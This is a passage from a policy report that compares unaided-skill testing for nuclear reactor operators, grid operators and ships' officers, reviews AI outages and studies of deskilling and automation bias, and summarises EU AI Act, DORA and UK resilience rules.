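The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who works a reactor's controls. Under the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* rules, each licence covers one plant and expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company.

Much of the emphasis on simulators comes from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. The crew misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant. NRC's *Operating Personnel* describes one of the reforms that followed, which aimed to make simulator training realistic enough to include several failures and errors at once. It also aimed to make operators better at diagnosing faults, a skill in which Casner's 747 pilots were also weak.

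Section 55.59 of the eCFR's *Licenses* rules requires nuclear reactor operators to requalify continuously, in cycles of up to two years. They take a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The written examination samples subjects such as reactor theory, safety systems and emergency procedures. In the operating test, operators must interpret alarms and instrument readings, use the controls in normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of a control-room team.

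Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties. This is a much higher minimum than a pilot's three landings in 90 days, although a quiet shift gives an operator little practice with emergencies.

Operators still have some automatic help in the test. A reactor's protection systems are designed to shut it down and start emergency cooling automatically, and operators are not expected to do without them. Operators must recognise what has happened, check that the automatic systems have worked and take over where they haven't. Section 55.59 lists 27 training exercises, 12 done every year and the rest every two years. Several involve manual control, such as changing the reactor's power by at least 10 percent with the control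 rods on manual. Another covers a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. With the NRC's approval, a plant can replace this list with its own programme, based on an analysis of its operators' jobs, much as airlines do under the Advanced Qualification Program.

### How the annual reactor test works

NRC inspectors use a checklist, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), to judge each plant's operator tests. Every operator should perform at least five tasks, including two in the control room or simulator and two out in the plant. At least 40 percent of the tasks must be "alternate path", meaning the usual method fails partway through and the operator has to find another. Each operator also takes part in at least two simulator scenarios, each of which should include at least five malfunctions, one of them after the crew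 has started its emergency procedures.

The NRC works much harder than the FAA to keep the test unpredictable. Plants test their crews over several weeks, and inspectors check that tests in different weeks share fewer than half of their tasks and scenario events. Plants must keep operators who have finished a task away from those who have not, and anyone who helped write the questions must be tested on different ones. This method avoids some of the unfairness that surprise can cause, but it needs a large stock of scenarios and people with time to write them.

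The examiners are the plant's own staff. The NRC used to examine every operator once during each six-year licence, and operators had to pass to renew it. *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) ended that requirement. At least two NRC inspectors now visit every two years, normally for a week, to watch the tests and check the plant's grades. Inspectors also watch training or tests at each site about four times a year. The plant's examiners have a conflict of interest similar to that of airline check pilots, but the NRC has a stronger remedy, because it can run the examination itself if it loses confidence in a plant's testing.

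Reactor operators who fail are retrained and tested again. The retest must be comparable to the part they failed but can't reuse exactly the same items, whereas a pilot may repeat the same manoeuvre minutes after being coached by an examiner. The law on removal from duty is less strict than this practice suggests, since Section 55.59 provides only that the NRC "may require" further training before a failed operator returns to licensed work. The rules the NRC has since adopted for new types of reactor, in the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, explicitly require the plant to remove the operator from duty until he or she has retrained and passed. However, they are less strict about timing and require a complete examination only once every two years.

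Testing a crew together can hide a weak member. The NRC's *Summary Of Licensed Operator Requalification Inspection Program Findings* (1995) warned that some nuclear plants tested whole crews with a procedure that did not ensure each operator was evaluated individually. Plants now report failure rates for individuals and crews separately.

Plants also spend a lot of time on training. The power company Southern Nuclear (2021) said its reactor operators spent one week in the classroom and simulator for every five.

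### Does the reactor regime work?

A 2010 incident at the H.B. Robinson nuclear plant in South Carolina shows the limits of licensing operators. Electrical fires and a reactor shutdown overwhelmed a licensed crew. According to the NRC's *Sample Selections for Reviewing Licensed Operator Examinations and Training* (2010), the operators were slow to notice important alarms and readings, did not recognise that the reactor's coolant was cooling down, and caused a second electrical fault and fire. One of them was busy with the fire procedure for so long that he could not watch the plant's instruments. The crew had never trained for a fire combined with the loss of several electrical supplies.

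The NRC responded by encouraging its inspectors to watch more complicated training scenarios, including ones in which instruments fail or operators must take manual control of automatic functions. It also reminded them that it had no requirements for the quantity or content of simulator training. Like the FAA's advice on hand-flying, the suggestion was sensible but not binding on plants.

The second incident happened on Christmas Day 2014, when the River Bend plant in Louisiana shut down unexpectedly and its operators had trouble with the system that supplies water to the reactor. The NRC concluded that the training simulator could not reproduce everything the crew faced, according to the trade publication NS Energy. As a result, some of the operators' actions complicated the shutdown. The NRC rated the failure "white", the second lowest of its four levels of seriousness.

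American regulations require a nuclear plant's simulator to respond as the plant would, and a simulator used to qualify new operators must also match the latest fuel load. But as with stalls in flight simulators, a simulator can reproduce only the behaviour its designers knew about. An early NRC review found strong technical grounds for using control-room replicas in licensing tests, but weaker evidence that they train people better.

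These cases don't show how often the regime fails, because investigators write up the shutdowns that go badly. They also don't show how much worse untrained crews would have done. A useful study would compare operators' test results with how they handled real shutdowns, but the NRC's account of its grading, *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025), cites no such comparison. It attributes errors to many things besides simulator training, such as stress, procedures and the layout of the controls.

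The NRC set its thresholds for action by expert judgement rather than deriving them from the risk that a failed operator poses. If more than 20 percent of operators or crews fail, inspectors record a deficiency, though usually not a violation. A failure rate of 40 percent can lead to a further inspection. The NRC considers that experience has supported these figures.

### Grid operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, the federal energy regulator approves them and they are legally binding. Grid operators in control rooms balance supply and demand and direct the switching of power lines. Much of what they know about the grid's condition comes from software that collects measurements and raises alarms.

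The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed on 14 August 2003, and its operators did not notice for more than an hour. Several power lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of unnoticed alarm failure. The joint American and Canadian investigation recommended that operators have at least five days of emergency training and drills a year.

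NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires the organisations that run the grid to staff their real-time control positions with certified operators. Uncertified people may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position. To be certified, operators must show minimum competency in areas that include emergency operations. If an organisation fails to staff a position with a certified operator, NERC assigns the violation the highest of its four severity levels. Auditors can check compliance because organisations must keep work schedules and certificate numbers.

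The examination tests knowledge on a computer at a test centre, so it is closer to the reactor operators' written paper than to their simulator test. Operators pass it once and then renew the certificate every three years, usually by completing continuing-education hours, some of them in simulations, so they could work for decades without a second examination. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires employers to develop their training systematically from the tasks that operators perform. Employers verify for themselves, without an outside examiner, that their operators can do these tasks.

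NERC deals with the loss of control-room tools mainly by placing duties on organisations. Each organisation must have a plan for moving to backup facilities within two hours if its main control centre stops working, and must test the plan every year by running on the backup for at least two hours. This is valuable practice, but the backup centre normally has its own software. The exercise therefore tests whether a team can switch to a second set of tools, and an auditor can learn little from it about how well the team would manage without any.

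Restoring the grid after a blackout is a better test of people. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so operators begin with the few that don't. They energise lines one at a time from these stations, then connect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would make the frequency drop and shut the generators down again. Operators almost never have to do this. NERC therefore requires restoration training every year, and the regional bodies that oversee the grid must hold two drills, exercises or simulations a year. Individual operators don't have to pass the training or drills to keep working.

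The record since 2003 is mixed. North America has not had another blackout on that scale, but utilities also changed how they trim trees, set protective equipment and monitor the grid, so nobody can attribute this to training. On 8 September 2011, a failure in Arizona spread through southern California in 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power. NERC and the federal regulator found that operators lacked an adequate real-time picture of the grid. Operators already had to be certified, but certification is of limited help when they can't see what is happening on their neighbours' lines.

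### Ships' officers

Satellite positioning has made much of a navigator's traditional work unnecessary. A modern ship's electronic chart display continuously shows the ship's position, so an officer no longer needs to work it out.

The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) requires officers to show that they can find a ship's position without satellite navigation before they take charge of a navigational watch on a large merchant ship. They must be able to use landmarks, navigation marks, the sun and stars, and dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using speed, heading and time. When countries revised the convention in 2010, they added training on electronic charts but kept the requirement for celestial navigation. Their guidance allows trainees to use electronic almanacs and calculation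 software, so a trainee may measure a star's angle by hand and leave the arithmetic to a computer.

Each country examines its own officers and issues their certificates. Officers must then revalidate their certificates at least every five years, for which medical fitness and 12 months of suitable sea service in that period are normally enough. The service counts in full even if the ship had a working satellite receiver throughout. STCW therefore tests the backup skill at the start of a career and relies on experience to maintain it, although officers now get little practice in it at sea. Gillen and Casner found the same weakness among pilots.

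International safety rules also require ships that rely on electronic charts to carry a backup, which is often a second electronic display. The second display helps if the first one breaks, but both may use the same satellite signals. If somebody jams those signals, the officer has to navigate by radar, landmarks or the stars.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows that having the skill to work without automation is not enough. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995, and about an hour later the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and displayed only small indications of the change. For the next 34 hours, the autopilot steered by the receiver's estimated positions, which did not account for wind and current. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course.

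The officers had a working radio-navigation receiver that would have revealed the error, and they passed buoys they could have checked. One officer reported sighting a buoy that he had not seen. The NTSB blamed their over-reliance on the automated equipment, among other causes. A test of celestial navigation would have done little for this crew, because nobody on the bridge knew they needed a backup. The officers needed the habit of comparing different sources of position, which an examiner can observe during an ordinary watch.

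The US Navy's concern was different, since an enemy may jam or falsify satellite signals and a warship has to keep going. The US Naval Academy, which trains many of the Navy's officers, dropped its demanding course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it obsolete. It resumed teaching the subject in the 2015–16 academic year, mainly because of fears about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. The new instruction took only a few hours and covered the basics.

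A few hours of teaching can show future officers how the method works in principle, but are unlikely to enable them to fix a ship's position reliably years later. The Academy's decision suggests that the Navy came to see losing the skill as a risk, but it is weaker evidence that a short course removes that risk. The Navy also had to rebuild teaching it had stopped, which is easier while officers who learned the old way are still serving.

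### What the three jobs share

The three regimes differ most in what happens after a person first qualifies:

| Job | What individuals must show | Retesting | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | Handling faults in the plant and simulator, and written knowledge | Operating test every year, written examination every two | The plant's staff, with NRC inspectors observing |
| Grid operators | Knowledge of grid operation, including emergencies | Usually none; training hours renew the certificate every three years | NERC for the examination, employers for the training |
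| Merchant ships' officers | Fixing a position by landmarks, dead reckoning and the stars | Usually none; sea service renews the certificate every five years | The country that issues the certificate |

In all three jobs, a regulator can test a named person and withhold their certificate. The emergencies can also be defined in advance. Loss of coolant, a regional blackout and loss of satellite positioning can each be reproduced in a simulator or an exercise, and an examiner can say roughly what a competent response looks like.

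Strict retesting is easier when there are few workplaces. The United States has fewer than 60 nuclear power sites, so the NRC can send a team to each one every two years. North America's grid control rooms are also few enough for NERC to audit. Ships' officers face the weakest retesting of the three groups. They work on tens of thousands of merchant ships under the flags of many countries, so testing every officer in a simulator each year would be a much larger undertaking. The number of workplaces is probably not the whole reason, because shipping also has no single regulator with powers like the NRC's.

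The harm is also large and visible. After Three Mile Island, the 2003 blackout and the Colgan crash, regulators could point to a particular control room or cockpit where people had misunderstood their situation. This makes it easier to justify spending on a skill that people may never need. It also means regulators tend to learn from the last accident, but Robinson's crew met a combination that nobody had rehearsed.

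Regulators can also decide that they no longer need human backup. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the NRC's new reactor rules create a category of plant whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident. These plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. Bainbridge's case for automatic shutdown supports this approach, provided the designers are right that nobody will have to step in.

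## What happens when people who work with AI have to work without it?

Pilots and reactor operators practice for automation failures that rarely happen. People who work with AI lose access to it more often, usually for a few hours. News reports on these outages give the number of complaints, but hardly anyone has recorded how well people worked during them.

### Outages and a suspension

Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, had outages on at least four days between June and November 2026. On 23 June, complaints from American users passed 8,000 on Downdetector, which tracks outages through user reports, according to Mint's *Is Claude down?*. The fault affected the chat service, the programming tool Claude Code and the interface that other companies' software uses to access the models. On 13 November, Claude failed twice, for about two hours and then two and a half, according to Hindustan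 Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. Microsoft 365 was also down that day, which cut Claude's connection to users' email and calendars.

*ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) says that on 3 September users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok at the same time, and some with Google's Gemini. More than 43,000 reports were about ChatGPT. A firm that planned to switch to a rival's AI during an outage might have found that one down too.

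These reports contain little about the work itself. During an outage in late August, one user pointed out that people who had left Claude working on tasks overnight would find them unfinished in the morning, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude down?*. Nobody was there to take over, so the staff's competence made little difference.

The longest interruption lasted 19 days and was caused by export controls, not a technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The government was acting on a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying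 Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Customers had no warning. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Its other models stayed available, so most customers could go back to an older one, and few could have come to depend on the suspended model, which was three days old. This was more like losing the autothrottle than losing all the automation. On 23 June, with the suspension still in force, the older models also failed for part of the day.

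### Three reasons for poor unaided work

People who do badly without AI may have lost a skill through lack of practice, or may never have learned it. They may also be used to deferring to the AI, either by accepting its output or by looking less carefully because the software is also checking. Deferring does most of its harm when the AI is in use and makes a mistake, but the habit could last for a while after the AI is switched off.

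More practice should restore a faded skill, but someone who never learned the skill needs teaching, and someone who defers to the AI may already be able to do the work well. Outage reports cannot show which of these three cases applies, so the evidence comes from studies in which researchers tested people without AI or gave them incorrect AI output.

### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

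*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off according to the date, because the centres were in a randomised trial. The paper compares examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

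The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Only four of the 19 doctors improved. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their careers averaged almost 28 years.

Detection did not fall for the most dangerous growths. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six in the earlier period. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but they suggest that any additional adenomas the doctors missed were mostly less advanced.

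### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations counted in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of about the same length. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The obvious way to check this would have been to measure how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, but the researchers had no data on that.

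The patients may also have differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors find adenomas more than twice as often in patients over 60 as in younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by splitting patients into under 60 and 60 or over, so age differences within each group could remain. They also did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred. But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

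The results of the examinations done with AI are a further reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients were comparable and the doctors as good as before, the detection rate with AI should have been around 34 percent. It was 25.3 percent, lower than before the centres had any AI. The doctors may have become worse even with the software running, but it is at least as likely that the patients that winter had fewer adenomas to find, or that hurried doctors missed more of them.

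Budzyń and colleagues instead suggested that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups were using AI on other days and had become worse without it. Deciding between these interpretations of the figures would require centres that went through the same winter without introducing AI, and this study had none.

Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to drop when measured again. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the biggest falls. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

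The authors became more cautious over time. The Hospitalist quoted them as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025, they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that clinical trials should determine whether the effect was genuine. They were replying to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which took its title from the study.

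If the decline was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors did 648 of the later examinations without AI, compared with 795 before, so they still had plenty of unaided practice. Osmani doubted that a clinician with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might instead have changed their habits. A doctor who is used to the software marking growths might search less actively when it is off.

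### Two studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and took the AI away completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors examine patients before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. It measured how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

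| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group had an apparent gain of more than four points, but this almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, because those who had started with the lowest rates did few of the last examinations.

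The results for the experienced doctors are the fairest comparison with Poland. They do not rule out a decline, because their confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one. AI had also made no measurable difference to these doctors' detection while it was in use, so they may never have come to rely on it. The measure is also more subjective, because doctors estimated the size of each growth by eye.

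Pedersen and colleagues, whose co-author Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, pointed to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian researchers suggested that any decline in performance might disappear after AI is removed. If so, both results would be right, and the decline would be caused by habit rather than lost skill.

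Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial about their study, reports that detection without AI did not get worse, based on more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who already detected adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients improved, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial contrasts this with a fall in detection among doctors in Poland, whom it wrongly calls "less experienced", since all of them were veterans. Okumura's team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues also noted that over three years doctors may improve or decline for reasons unrelated to AI.

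The evidence that AI causes experienced professionals to lose a skill is therefore weak, and weaker than the evidence on pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who landed often with pilots who rarely did, whereas the endoscopists kept practising throughout. One advantage of studying colonoscopy is that researchers can measure results in real patients, whereas the pilot studies took place in simulators.

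Breast screening may be closer to long-haul flying, because radiologists who read far fewer images get far less practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44 percent and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial measured cancers found and missed, which is the right test of the screening programme, but it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would read alone after several years of working with AI.

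### Learning with AI

People still learning a skill have fared worse, and the evidence comes from randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python at least weekly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them had to write two short programs with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and half worked from documentation and web searches. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

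The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, so on average they learned less for almost no gain in speed. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why a program fails. The engineers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to solve them, which probably taught them something about debugging. Engineers would also need this skill to correct an AI's code or take over from it.

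How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code or relied on it to fix their errors mostly scored below 40 percent, while those who asked for explanations or made sure they understood the code it produced scored 65 percent or more. But each group was very small, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more motivated ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

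The engineers had a single session with a new library and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether AI users would catch up over months of work. It also did not test skill loss, because none of the engineers had the skill at the start. Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools, published the research, but commercial bias is unlikely to explain a result so unhelpful to its own products.

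Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers, or with only their notes and textbooks. The students then sat an exam with no help.

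The ordinary chatbot raised grades in the practice sessions by 48 percent, and the tutoring version raised them by 127 percent. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those without AI, despite their large gains in practice. Students in the ordinary chatbot group did not think they had learned less. Gillen's pilots also overrated their unaided skill.

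The evidence on writing is thinner. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This shows that they had paid little attention to the text, but not that they had become worse writers. Only 18 of the 54 returned for the final session, when the researchers took ChatGPT away from those who had been using it.

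The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists performed no worse after a period with AI than before it, though three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. One important difference from the Turkish students is that the endoscopists still had to steer the camera, inspect the spots the software marked and decide, while a chatbot can do a student's entire exercise.

Of the three effects, the failure to acquire a skill has the strongest evidence, because researchers randomly assigned people to use AI and then tested them without it. No research on pilots is quite like this. The pilots Casner studied had all learned raw-data flying thoroughly, and the Air France 447 crew, who had missed some of the training they needed, are a single case. Bainbridge predicted that later generations would lack the skills of those who once ran the plant by hand. Experiments on programmers and schoolchildren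 support this prediction better than the evidence from aviation does, but they lasted hours or weeks, while a career lasts decades.

### Deferring to an AI that is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent.

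General warnings about AI may not be enough. In a randomised trial included in Sánchez's review, erroneous advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Expecting help may also change how carefully people look. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support, and another in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was running. Less eye movement is consistent with waiting for the software to point things out, but it does not prove worse care, since a doctor might be searching more efficiently.

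People do not always defer to AI, even when they should. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians evidently did not adopt its better answers. People may respond very differently to an image marked by AI than to a long AI-written argument for a diagnosis, so a result from one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

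The experiments show fairly clearly that wrong advice misleads people, including experts, but they show less about how often this happens at work. Researchers have to include many wrong suggestions to measure the effect. A good system in a clinic may be wrong so seldom that users stop checking, which would make them more likely to accept its errors. But real consequences for patients might make users more careful. According to Sánchez, the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

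Aviation and shipping have the same problem, but investigators there can reconstruct what happened from flight recorders and logs. The pilot flying Air France 447 probably tried to follow misleading flight director bars, and the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a wrong position. A hospital or an office rarely has a record of what the AI suggested, what the person would have decided alone and who turned out to be right.

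Deferring to AI is also the effect that a test without AI is most likely to miss. A radiologist might read X-rays well on her own and still accept a wrong suggestion from the AI the next morning.

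## What do current rules require of organisations that use AI?

A hospital that reads X-rays with the help of AI can run into trouble in several ways. Its radiologists may accept a wrong suggestion, its reading room may fall behind when the software stops working, or a radiologist may turn out to be unable to read the images alone. A different kind of duty addresses each problem:

- an oversight duty, under which the staff who use an AI system must be able to understand it, question its output and stop it
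- a continuity duty, under which the organisation must be able to keep its essential work going without the system
- an individual duty, under which a named person must be able to do the task unaided and must prove it

An organisation can meet one of these duties and fail the others. A bank might move its work to another supplier's model within minutes even though nobody on its staff could do that work by hand. Aviation regulators impose the individual duty on captains, and the NRC imposes it on reactor operators.

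### AI literacy in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use the systems in their work. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), its most consequential change was to postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure (listed in Annex III of the Act), and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices (covered by Annex I).

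Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. The amendment weakened it but left it in force. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the article now states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

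In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators wrote that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

The amendment may change little in practice. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* had already advised that Article 4 did not oblige employers to measure what their staff know about AI. The think tank interface concluded in a 2026 policy brief that compliance now depends on adopting measures proportionate to the systems, roles and circumstances. The think tank also found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. It argued that the depth of knowledge should depend on the worker's role, and that someone needs a way to measure that knowledge.

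Even a strict literacy rule would not have preserved people's ability to work without AI. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harm. An insurance clerk could meet this definition and still be unable to assess a claim without the software. AI literacy is also weak protection against wrong output. In the trial that Sánchez reviewed, incorrect AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

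### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 mainly governs how providers design high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
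- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Someone who decides not to use the system must do the task another way or leave it undone, and Article 14 does not require that person to be able to do it without the system. A stop button is enough for an AI that ranks job applicants, because the applications can wait. But some work in hospitals and on power grids cannot be paused, and neither can flying an aircraft.

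The provision that comes closest to requiring human work concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. They must compare the evidence themselves, but nobody has to test how well they do it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work.

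The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It sets no examination, testing interval or pass standard, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

The "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires of overseers probably does not include the ability to do the task themselves. The Act's preamble links this competence above all to AI literacy, and some overseers do not need to match the system. Someone supervising software that screens millions of card payments, for example, only has to recognise when it is going wrong. A regulator could still argue for the broader reading, because a person who can't read an X-ray can hardly know when to override software that reads it. Courts have not settled the question because Article 26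 does not apply yet.

The amending law delayed both Articles without changing their wording. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some Annex I products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, and has until August 2027 to specify them.

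Annex I of the EU AI Act puts aviation in a group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Aviation, the sector with the strictest tests of unaided skill, will therefore not get its oversight rules directly from the Act.

Article 26 could still help preserve skills indirectly. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and in a hospital these logs could supply part of the missing record of what the AI suggested. Deployers must also stop using a system without undue delay if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An organisation could therefore be legally required to work without the AI at short notice, but Article 26 does not require it to plan for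 this.

### Resilience rules for banks and insurers

Financial regulators do require such plans. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It covers information technology in general, so it applies to an AI system that a bank relies on, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

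Firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to the systems behind their critical or important functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks in these tests and practise switching from their main systems to backups. Supervisors also select certain firms for a tougher exercise, normally held at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems.

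DORA does not require manual working. Its detailed standards require tests to check whether staff can respond adequately to a scenario, but that response can be to start up a second data centre. NERC's tests of backup control centres do not require manual working either.

Another DORA requirement is more relevant to firms that buy AI from outside. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented and sufficiently tested plan for leaving that supplier, by switching to another or bringing the work in-house. After the simultaneous chatbot problems of 3 September, a firm that takes this requirement seriously would have to consider losing several suppliers at once, and it might then have to fall back on people.

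Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced rules in March 2022 that focus on services instead of technology. Firms must identify their important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each service, a firm must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it could accept. It must then map the people, processes and technology that support the service, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

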